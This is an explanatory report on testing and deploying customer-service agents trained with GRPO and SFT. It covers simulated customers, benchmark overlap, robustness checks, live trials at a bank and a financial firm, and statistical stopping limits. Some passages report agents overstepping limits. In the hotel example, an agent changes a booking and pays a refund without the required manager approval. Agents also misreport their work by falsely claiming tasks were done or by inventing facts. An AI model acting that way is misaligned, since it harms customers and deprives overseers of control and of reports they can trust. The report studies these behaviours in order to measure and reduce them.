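| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

User simulators tend to write a courteous paragraph with a name, an email address and an order number, where a person might just write "my kettle leaks" and wait. When something goes wrong, people are more likely to complain, while simulators more often suggest another way to proceed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to fix this by using their findings to write more realistic instructions for GPT-5-mini, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

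*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulators made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so the shop can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. If training helps mainly on moderately difficult requests, a simulated test could misstate the gain even when the overall success rate looks right.

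Some simulators also fail to follow their instructions. Barres and colleagues had two annotators per conversation check the simulated customers in τ²-bench. The customers made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones, and these errors made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively. Training on such conversations would penalise the agent for the customer's mistakes. The telecom simulator was more reliable because it operated a simulated phone, whose state limited what it could do and report.

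Zhou, Sun and colleagues also report that participants judged 70.6% of the attempts automatically scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be failed or only partly successful. Neither measure is fully reliable, because many of the answer keys were faulty and a customer may be very satisfied with a refund that the policy forbids.

The study used one fixed agent, so it doesn't show whether gains from training shrink when people replace simulators. To test this at modest cost, the shop could follow the researchers' advice and use several simulators to compare its agents broadly, then ask people to repeat a smaller set of easy and hard requests. The shop could then check whether the trained agent is still ahead.

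### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A more demanding check uses a test that other people built. Ionov, Marshalova and Malykh (2026) did this for dialogue-state tracking, keeping an up-to-date record of what a customer wants, in *Call, Reward, Repeat*. If someone asks for an Italian restaurant in the centre, the model outputs a call such as `find_restaurant(food="italian", area="centre")`. They trained models on conversations from five datasets and tested them on a sixth, MultiWOZ, which has 1,000 test conversations. They measured accuracy as the share of turns where the entire record is correct.

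| Model | MultiWOZ version | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2.1 | 37.7% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2.4 | 41.3% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2.1 | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2.4 | 44.8% | 52.0% |

This is unusually good evidence for GRPO itself, because both methods used the same conversations and the results are averages over five runs. GRPO's advantage was also slightly larger on version 2.4, which has fewer labelling errors, so the gain doesn't seem to come from matching those errors.

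The test data resembled the training data more than the change of dataset suggests. Both datasets cover restaurants, hotels and taxis, so the conversations and argument names changed more than the subjects did. The experiment also measured correct records, not invented calls. Its reward gives full marks for making no call when none is necessary, but the researchers drew their GRPO examples from turns that contain calls, so the models probably had little training in when not to make one.

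For customer-service agents, the usual transfer test is to train on τ-bench and test on τ²-bench. Modecrua and colleagues trained on the airline tasks of the first, tested on those of the second, and describe the two sets as non-overlapping. Other sources make this hard to believe:

- Barres and colleagues present only telecom as new, and τ²-bench has exactly as many airline and retail tasks as τ-bench.
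- *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) gives a single list of airline and retail tools for both benchmarks.
- *MAD-OPD* (2026) uses a release of τ²-bench with more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks, which suggests that the maintainers corrected old tasks instead of writing new ones.

Most of the airline test therefore probably consists of tasks from the training set, some with corrected answers. Comparing the customer names and reservation numbers in the two task files would quickly confirm or rule this out. Until someone does that, the airline gains are better evidence that the agent learned its training tasks than that it can handle new ones. The simulated customer did change, from DeepSeek-V3 in training to GPT-4.1 in the test, so the agent hadn't merely adapted to one simulator.

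An agent trained on airline tasks succeeded in 77.4% of retail tasks and 32.0% of telecom tasks, which involve different tools and rules. Without the untrained model's scores on the same tasks, these figures don't show whether the airline training helped, hurt or made no difference.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide this missing baseline in *Rollout-Time Intervention*. They trained Qwen3-8B on tasks from a separate dataset, AReaL, and tested it on τ²-bench. Ordinary GRPO raised success from 45.6% to 67.5% in retail and from 31.0% to 46.5% in airline, but left telecom at 36.8%. The retail and airline gains are too large to attribute to luck and suggest that GRPO can improve how an agent handles new requests.

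In telecom, the agent must ask the customer to use her own tools, such as an airplane mode switch. Chen, Ding and colleagues found that their agent often treated these tools as its own and kept trying to call them. They don't report how often it made these invented calls before and after GRPO, but training that fixed this should have raised the telecom score.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what its own agent has learned, the shop can repeat its test with one change each time. It has to run the untrained agent as well, since a change may make the requests harder for both. The result is the share of the gain that the trained agent keeps:

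share kept = (untrained rate − trained rate, after the change) ÷ (untrained rate − trained rate, on the original test)

Suppose the shop counts a conversation as a failure if the agent invents something, breaks the policy or wrongly refuses to help, and that training reduced failures on the original test from 20% to 10%. These figures and the results below are made up to show how to read such results.

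| Test | Untrained | Trained | Gain | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20% | 10% | 10 points | |
| Next month's conversations | 22% | 13% | 9 points | 90% |
| `find_order` renamed `get_purchase` | 20% | 12% | 8 points | 80% |
| `track_parcel` added | 24% | 18% | 6 points | 60% |
| `issue_refund` removed | 30% | 26% | 4 points | 40% |
| Refunds end after 14 days, not 30 | 25% | 30% | −5 points | −50% |
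| Another judge | 12% | 6% | 6 points | 60% |
| Another harness | 22% | 15% | 7 points | 70% |

A much smaller gain on later conversations would mean that the shop had picked a lucky checkpoint or that customers had started asking for different things. To find out which, the shop can test on unused conversations from the original month. If the gain is smaller there too, luck is the more likely cause.

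If a tool is renamed but its job and description stay the same, an agent that reads the tool list should perform almost as well as before. If failures rise, the shop should look for calls to the old name, `find_order`, which would mean that the agent had memorised it.

One test is to add a tool the agent didn't have during training, such as `track_parcel`. During training, the right answer to "Where is my parcel?" was that the agent couldn't track parcels. Once the tool is available, that answer is wrong. An agent that keeps giving it has learned a stock reply instead of checking its tools, and the shop counts this as a wrongful refusal.

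The shop should test the agent with `issue_refund` removed, even if the deployed agent is always supposed to have the tool, because software can become unavailable without warning. Without the tool, the agent should hand over customers who qualify for a refund. If it announces refunds anyway, the training has taught it how a refund conversation usually ends but not to check that it can make the payment.

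**A changed policy clause.** The shop changes the limit in the text returned by `read_policy` from 30 days to 15 and tests requests from days 10, 20 and 41. Only the answer for day 20 changes. In the table, the trained agent does worse than the untrained one because it still applies the 30-day rule it learned in training. The shop can check the log to see whether the agent skipped `read_policy` or read the new limit and ignored it. If few requests fall between days 15 and 30, the overall rate will hide the problem, so the shop should report those requests separately.

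**Another judge.** The share of the gain kept can mislead when the judge changes. The second judge flags fewer conversations from both agents, so the gain is only six points, but training halved the failures under both judges. At T-Tech, the gap measured with Kimi K3 was 3.0 points, 60% of the gap measured with GPT-5.5, although the relative reduction was larger with Kimi K3. The shop should therefore compare relative reductions and worry if the second judge's labels show a much smaller one, or none.

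The shop can also test the agent in a different harness by rewording the instructions, reordering the tools, changing the error messages or lowering the reasoning limit, each in a separate run. A drop would show which parts of the setup the agent depends on. T-Tech reports the trained agent's rates at different reasoning limits but not the SFT agent's at the same limits, so its figures don't show what share of the gain over SFT remains.

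The published experiments cover this list unevenly. Stoianov and colleagues tested later conversations, other judges and parts of the harness, but they acknowledge that their results don't establish long-term robustness to changes in product rules. The shop can change its refund limit overnight, so it should test a trained agent under changed rules itself before trusting it with payments.

The tests also need enough conversations. With 1,000 per agent, each gain in the table has a margin of error of three to four points, and the difference between two gains has one of four to five. The shop could therefore be fairly confident about the losses from the removed tool and the 14-day rule, but not about the loss from renaming `find_order`.

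If the agent fails the 14-day test, the shop can add training requests with varied limits, so that the agent can get the right answer only by reading the policy. It should then test the agent on a limit that wasn't in the training, such as 21 days, because passing the 14-day test would no longer show that the agent reads the policy.

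## Trials of trained agents in live service

In a live trial, an agent serves unselected customers, who can argue, misunderstand it or come back the next day. Companies tend to launch a new model together with new tools, documents and checks, so the trial also measures the effects of those changes. T-Tech and Liu both report large improvements in service, but only T-Tech randomly assigned customers to different agents.

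### T-Tech's agents before launch

T-Tech's agent answers questions about a bank's referral bonuses. Its seven tools only read data, so the agent can't pay a bonus or change an application, and the harness rejects any call with invalid arguments. The results therefore cover what the agent tells customers, not how often it attempts a bad call or how safely it would handle payments.

Stoianov and colleagues compared several versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 500 conversations that the old bot had passed to staff. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

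| Agent | Text answers flagged | Conversations with a text answer | Conversations with a flagged answer | Customer's need addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 68.6% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 89.0% |
| Qwen with an evolved prompt | 58.6% | 70.9% | 41.5% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 71.7% | 12.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with self-critique | 15.8% | 70.9% | 11.2% | 82.9% |
| SFT | 13.6% | 60.2% | 8.2% | 80.4% |
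| SFT, then GRPO | 9.4% | 77.0% | 7.2% | 74.2% |
| GRPO | 8.6% | 88.9% | 7.6% | 71.5% |

SFT and GRPO have almost the same rate per conversation because the GRPO agent answered many more customers. Both rates are far below the untrained model's 49.6%, so training clearly helped here. However, 500 conversations are too few to tell whether the differences among the last three rows are real.

The researchers evolved the prompt to try to get the same improvement without training. GPT-5.5 proposed changes to the instructions and tool descriptions, and the researchers kept whichever of 50 versions did best on 100 conversations. The comparison slightly disadvantages prompting, because the search optimised F1 and not the final reward. But GRPO with an F1 reward had already cut the flag rate to 32.5%, so training did much better even with a similar target.

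The SFT agent learned from conversations produced by GPT-5.5, and its low answer rate comes from changes the researchers made to this training data. In about 5% to 7% of cases, early versions kept repeating a call that had returned nothing, even after a warning from the harness to stop. The researchers added examples in which the agent responds to this warning by leaving the conversation. They then discarded every example whose answer the judge had flagged, but kept all those that ended without an answer. This filter cut flagged answers from 19.5% to 13.6%, but it also raised the share of conversations that the agent returned to general routing from 15.2% to 22.9%. A company that filters its examples this way should expect its agent to answer less often.

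The GRPO run was short, at 40 steps. Each step sampled eight attempts at each of 256 requests, for a total of about 82,000 rollouts. The run used Dr. GRPO's advantage, which is not divided by the standard deviation, and had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. GRPO trained only a small set of added parameters, while SFT changed the whole model, so the two agents differ in which parameters were trained as well as in algorithm and data.

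The overall flag rate combines several faults, and GRPO did not reduce them all.

| Judge's flag | SFT, share of answers | GRPO, share of answers | SFT, share of conversations | GRPO, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact from outside the evidence | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Distortion of the evidence | 10.2% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| Contradiction of the evidence | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
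| Rule violation | 12.2% | 6.3% | 7.3% | 5.6% |

GRPO cut the number of invented facts per conversation by about four-fifths, but it didn't reduce distortions of facts found in a source. Stoianov and colleagues illustrate the difference with two constructed examples. An SFT agent might promise a bonus within eight days when no source mentions that deadline. A GRPO agent might read that a customer's status updates within 96 hours, then wrongly tell her that the bonus will arrive within that time.

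### Five agents on live traffic

Before the first live trial, specialists checked the candidate agents' replies to 20 conversations for erratic or harmful behaviour. T-Tech then ran five agents side by side for nine days, with 19,118 customers. Each agent received 10% of the eligible traffic. Experts reviewed 800 conversations from each of the three trained agents for critical errors, the most serious kind of wrong advice.

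| Agent | Conversations closed without staff | Change in staff time per customer | Critical errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 63.3% | | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | not reported |
| SFT | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% (2.1–4.6%) |
| GRPO, rewarded for operators' style | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% (1.8–4.1%) |
| GRPO, final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% (0.4–1.8%) |

In the reviewed samples, the final agent made critical errors in about 7 conversations and the SFT agent in about 25. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The error rate is also calculated per conversation, so handling more customers would not in itself lower it.

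The same reviewers found factual claims that neither the documents nor the tool results supported in 5.0% of the SFT agent's answers and 0.6% of the final agent's. If each agent answered the same share of conversations live as it did offline, that is about 3.0% and 0.5% of all conversations, close to the offline rates for facts from outside the evidence. The live trial therefore supports the narrower offline finding that this GRPO agent rarely states facts it didn't retrieve. The agents were nearly tied on overall flags despite this difference because most flags were for distortions and rule violations.

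The style-trained agent was also trained with GRPO, but its critical-error rate was about the same as the SFT agent's. The two GRPO agents differed in their reward, so the improvement should not be credited to GRPO alone.

GPT-5.5, which T-Tech did not train, closed slightly more conversations than the final agent, although the difference is within the margin of error. Most of the gain in closed conversations therefore seems to come from replacing the old bot with a capable model that has suitable tools. T-Tech wanted to control costs and avoid depending on an outside supplier, and training helped it get nearly the same service from a model it could run itself. The gap in closed conversations between SFT and the final agent is 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

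T-Tech did not test the untrained Qwen model with customers, so the trial can't show how much training improved it in live service. The experts' review also did not produce a critical-error rate for GPT-5.5, the commercial model. The live results therefore don't establish that the trained agent was safer than GPT-5.5, although the offline test suggests it may have been.

### The final agent against the old bot

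T-Tech next compared the final agent with the old bot for eight days, giving each 45% of eligible traffic. The old bot followed a tree of 20 predefined scenarios. It used classifiers and text patterns to choose a branch, then looked up records or returned a prewritten answer.

| Outcome | Old bot | GRPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without staff | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Staff time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
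| Customer wrote again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customer wrote again within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Customer asked for a person | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Mean satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Reviewed interactions with any consultation error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Reviewed conversations with a critical error | not reported | 0.7% |

The share of conversations closed rose by 17.5 points, with an interval of 16.4 to 18.8. A conversation also counts as closed if the customer gives up, so the fall in repeat contacts is important supporting evidence. Satisfaction was slightly lower with the new agent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and customers rated only about one in eleven of its conversations.

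This trial compares whole systems. The new agent had a different model, revised documents, a new harness, and a tool for finding missing applications that the old bot lacked. Stoianov and colleagues attribute at most two of the 17.5 points to that tool, because the agent used it in 2.0% of conversations. They did not isolate the effects of the other changes.

The fall in consultation errors also provides little evidence about invention. Nearly all of it came from a drop in actions unrelated to the customer's need, from 17.1% to 1.5% of reviewed interactions. The old bot returned prewritten text, so it could easily choose the wrong text but had little opportunity to make up a deadline. Replacing it with a language model may have increased invention while making the service much better overall. Without a critical-error rate for the old bot, the trial can't show which system made serious mistakes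 more often.

The final agent closed 84.4% of conversations in the first trial and 80.8% in the second, while the old bot closed 63.3% in both. Some decline is normal after a team picks the best of several candidates, but with thousands of customers in each arm, luck probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Five weeks after launch

T-Tech launched the agent and monitored it for about five weeks. In the four complete weeks from 21 September to 18 October 2026, the weekly average share of conversations closed without staff ranged from 84.4% to 87.8%. At least 90% of replies arrived within the company's 90-second limit, and T-Tech recorded no operational incidents.

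Other figures were less favourable. Mean satisfaction was about 4.1, down from 4.38 in the trial. Reviewers found consultation errors of any severity in 1,644 of 13,615 conversations (12.1%), compared with 9.3% in the trial. The trial's rate comes from only a few hundred interactions, so the rise in errors could be due to chance. Stoianov and colleagues point out that the mix of customers may also have changed once the trial ended.

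No group of customers still uses the old bot, so the company can't tell whether the agent got worse or the requests got harder. The number of closed conversations rose as satisfaction fell, which is a good reason not to judge an agent by that number alone.

### A financial assistant measured before and after

Liu reports a deployment where the agent's mistakes could matter more. The agent served over 80 financial advisers, who sent it more than 1,200 queries a day, and drew on over 15 internal systems. It replaced a chain of separate models that classified each request, extracted the details and chose a route.

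According to the abstract, three months of live operation raised task completion from 62% to 91%, cut tool errors from 38% to 14%, and cut violations of financial rules from 12% to 0.8%. The same six numbers appear in the paper's table of results on 500 stored test queries, as the scores of the old system and the final agent. The table of live results includes none of these measures. Live service is very unlikely to have reproduced every test score exactly, so the figures are best read as offline results.

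The actual live figures describe how advisers used the assistant.

| Live measure | Old system | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers retried by hand | 28% | 9% |
| Advisers abandoned the request | 35% | 14% |
| Time to handle a consultation | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Adviser satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

These improvements are large, but they come from comparing one period with another. Advisers may have learned to ask better questions, and the mix of questions may have changed as daily use grew by half. Liu argues against a novelty effect because satisfaction rose from 4.0 in the first week to 4.3 in the twelfth. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't separate the effect of training from the effects of other changes.

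One such change was the addition of composite tools, which combine several lookups in one call. Liu credits them with reducing the average number of calling rounds from 4.2 to 2.8. The offline results show the same fall between the old system and the fully trained agent, so the paper attributes the same improvement to both the tools and the training. Consultations could be shorter as much because of the new tools as because of GRPO.

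The assistant was also retrained every two or three weeks, so three months of service probably covered four to six versions. The live figures therefore reflect repeated training and repair rather than the performance of a single trained model.

### Where the invented tool names went

Liu reports that the share of tool calls that used a made-up tool name fell from about 8% after SFT to under 1% after GRPO. This result is also offline and comes from the same test set. Liu attributes the fall across the GRPO stage to the combined effect of three safeguards: the prompt listed every valid tool at each step, the software checked each name and returned an error with the valid options if it was invalid, and about 5% of the SFT examples showed an agent recovering from such an error.

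It is therefore unclear how much GRPO contributed. Its reward penalised invented names, so the trained model may well propose fewer of them. But the paper doesn't establish whether the name check was already running when the rate was 8%, or whether a rejected name that the agent then corrected still counted towards that rate. Running the SFT and GRPO agents with and without the check, and counting invented names before the check acts on them, would measure GRPO's effect.

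Violations raise a similar problem, because after GRPO the final agent also went through DPO on the compliance officers' preference pairs.

| System | Tool error rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old chain of models | 38% | 12.0% |
| SFT | 38% | 10.5% |
| SFT, then PPO with a success-or-failure reward | 26% | 8.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO with the same kind of reward | 21% | 6.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO with added correctness scores | 22% | 6.2% |
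| SFT, then GRPO with multiplied scores, then DPO | 14% | 0.8% |

SFT left the tool error rate at the old system's level, and both kinds of reinforcement learning then reduced it. Since all these runs began from the same SFT model, this is useful evidence that learning from scored attempts helped. GRPO's five-point lead over PPO is about as large as its margin of error, so the evidence that GRPO works better than PPO is weak.

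The violation rate fell most in the last row, which introduced both the multiplied reward and DPO. Liu credits DPO, which is plausible because the tool error rate hardly changed during that stage and the DPO pairs concerned the improper remarks that automated checks missed. But Liu reports no violation rate for the multiplied reward before DPO. If the 0.8% rate covers all 500 queries, it represents four violations, and Liu doesn't specify who or what identified them. If the test relied on the same automated checks as the reward, it could have missed subtler violations.

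Liu analysed 200 queries that the final agent failed, but an agent that completes 91% of 500 queries fails only 45 in one run. The 200 could come from repeated runs or from several versions of the agent, and the paper doesn't say which. Of these failures, 39% involved wrong argument values, 26% a missing call and 9% an invented tool name. Whatever their source, they suggest that wrong argument values, such as wrong order numbers, are a bigger concern for the shop than invented tools.

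### A policy breach removed in simulation

In a published Microsoft experiment, training removed a clear policy breach, though the customers were simulated and the agent was not in live service. *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026) describes an agent that receives a request to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change anyway, paid a refund, and told the traveller that everything was done.

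After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, the model left the booking and its payments untouched in all 20 attempts. The reward was based on the records the model left, not on what it told the traveller. The same kind of check had shown that an earlier agent claimed to have added a quiet-room request that was not in the booking.

This is encouraging for the kitchenware shop, whose agent, unlike T-Tech's, will have a refund tool. But 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true breach rate as high as 14%, and the hotel request is a single task chosen as an illustration. Across the full set of 507 tasks, the model passed all 20 attempts on 107, up from 38, and failed at least once on the other 400.

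### Separating the training from the harness

To measure the effect of training, the shop needs more than an old-system arm and a new-system arm. Each arm should differ from the one before it in only one respect.

| Arm | Tools and harness | Model | Added effect it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | Old bot | |
| B | New | Untrained | New model, tools and harness |
| C | New | SFT | Imitation |
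| D | New | GRPO with rules and judges | Learning from scored attempts |
| E | New | The same, plus a learned reward model | Preferences |

Suppose failures affect 12% of conversations in arm A, 7% in arm B and 4% in arm D. Comparing A with D would suggest that training cut the failure rate by eight percentage points, but the comparison of B with D shows that it cut the rate by three. A small shop without enough customers for five arms could drop C and E, but it needs B to justify paying for the training.

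Arm B may be too unreliable for real customers, since T-Tech's untrained model gave a flagged answer in half of its offline conversations. If so, the shop can run the model in shadow mode. The model receives each live message and produces its next call or reply, but the harness only records the output, without sending it or paying anything. Shadow mode can't show how the customer would respond to the untrained model, because the real conversation continues from another agent's reply.

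The harness should also count, for each arm, how many bad calls the model attempted and how many got through. If training halves the number attempted, the model has changed, but if only the number that got through falls, the improvement came from the checks. Keeping both counts takes a few lines of code and would have cleared up most of the doubt about Liu's invented tool names.

### Assigning customers and reviewing their conversations

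The shop should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to an arm. A customer who writes about her kettle on Monday and again on Thursday should get the same agent both times, because the first conversation may have led to the second. A fixed rule based on her customer number can do this. The shop should then analyse all her conversations under that arm, including those that went to staff. T-Tech did both, and its intervals account for customers who wrote several times.

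The arms can still affect each other through the shared queue for staff. If one agent hands over too many customers, everyone in the queue waits longer and the other arms look slower too, so the shop should record waiting times separately. It should also keep following customers after an eight-day trial ends, since a dispute over a wrong refund may arrive weeks later.

T-Tech's review procedure is a good example to follow. Its assessors had trained and passed an examination. They received random conversations from all arms in mixed order, without knowing which agent had taken part or how the automatic judge had scored them. An error counted when at least three of five assessors chose the same category. Blinding probably works better when comparing two language models than when comparing one with the old bot, whose prewritten answers are easy to recognise.

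The three-of-five rule makes the results more consistent, but it excludes mistakes that fewer than three assessors notice, so T-Tech's 0.7% may be an underestimate. A stricter rule would suit the shop's payments, with a case going to a senior colleague if even one assessor suspects a forbidden refund. Code can check the date and amount of every refund, so the assessors can look for false statements, improper disclosures and needless refusals.

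### Limits that stop the trial

T-Tech's acceptance limit allowed critical errors in up to 5% of reviewed conversations. All three trained agents passed, including two with about three times the final agent's critical-error rate, so the limit didn't help to choose among them. A 5% limit may be reasonable for advice that a person can correct later, but the shop needs lower limits for actions and a separate limit for each kind of harm.

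For the worst errors, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger, the shop should stop the agent after the first case and find the cause. For forbidden refunds, it might accept a rate of up to 0.5% and decide in advance when to check and how many cases would end the trial.

| Conversations so far | Expected at a rate of 0.5% | Stop at |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 11 |

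An agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit has less than a 5% chance of triggering any of these stops. One with a true rate of 3% has about an 85% chance of triggering the first. The shop should set the schedule in advance, because anyone who runs an ordinary significance test every morning will eventually get an alarming result by chance.

Reaching 1,000 conversations without a stop doesn't prove that the agent is within the limit. For errors that haven't appeared at all, statisticians use the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

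n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

An agent that makes no errors in 1,000 conversations could still have an error rate of 0.3%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%, a shop needs 3,000 conversations without an error, or about 4,700 if one error occurs.

Only conversations in which the error could happen should count towards n. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a month, and in 200 of them the customer wants a refund after the deadline. A month without a forbidden refund shows only that the agent grants fewer than about 1.5% of late requests. If a rumour spreads that the shop is generous with late refunds, the number of such requests could rise quickly.

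The shop can also limit the damage while it collects this evidence. At first, the agent could prepare each refund for a staff member to approve. The log would record what the agent would have done, and this would take only staff time. Next, the agent could pay small refunds by itself for a tenth of customers, with a daily cap on the total, before the shop raises the cap or the share of customers.

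### Keeping a comparison after launch

After launch, the shop should leave about 5% of customers on the previous system. If satisfaction then falls in both groups, the customers or their requests have probably changed. If it falls only among customers using the new agent, the agent is the more likely cause. T-Tech's later figures would be much easier to interpret with such a comparison group. The shop also needs experts to review a random sample every week, because alerts only detect the kinds of failure somebody expected.

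Even a small change to the model requires a new test. Liu's team can add a tool in three to five working days by writing 50 to 100 examples and running a short round of GRPO, but training on the new tool could change how the agent uses the old ones. After each round, the shop should rerun its held-out requests and then release the new version to a small share of customers before the rest.

A new error message, a lower reasoning limit, an updated search tool or a new rule can also change the agent's behaviour without any training. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, it should first put the new limit into the payment software, so that a late refund fails even if the agent approves it. It should then update the text that `read_policy` returns, test requests on both sides of the new deadline, and restart the count of forbidden refunds from zero, because the earlier months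 of good results came under a different rule.
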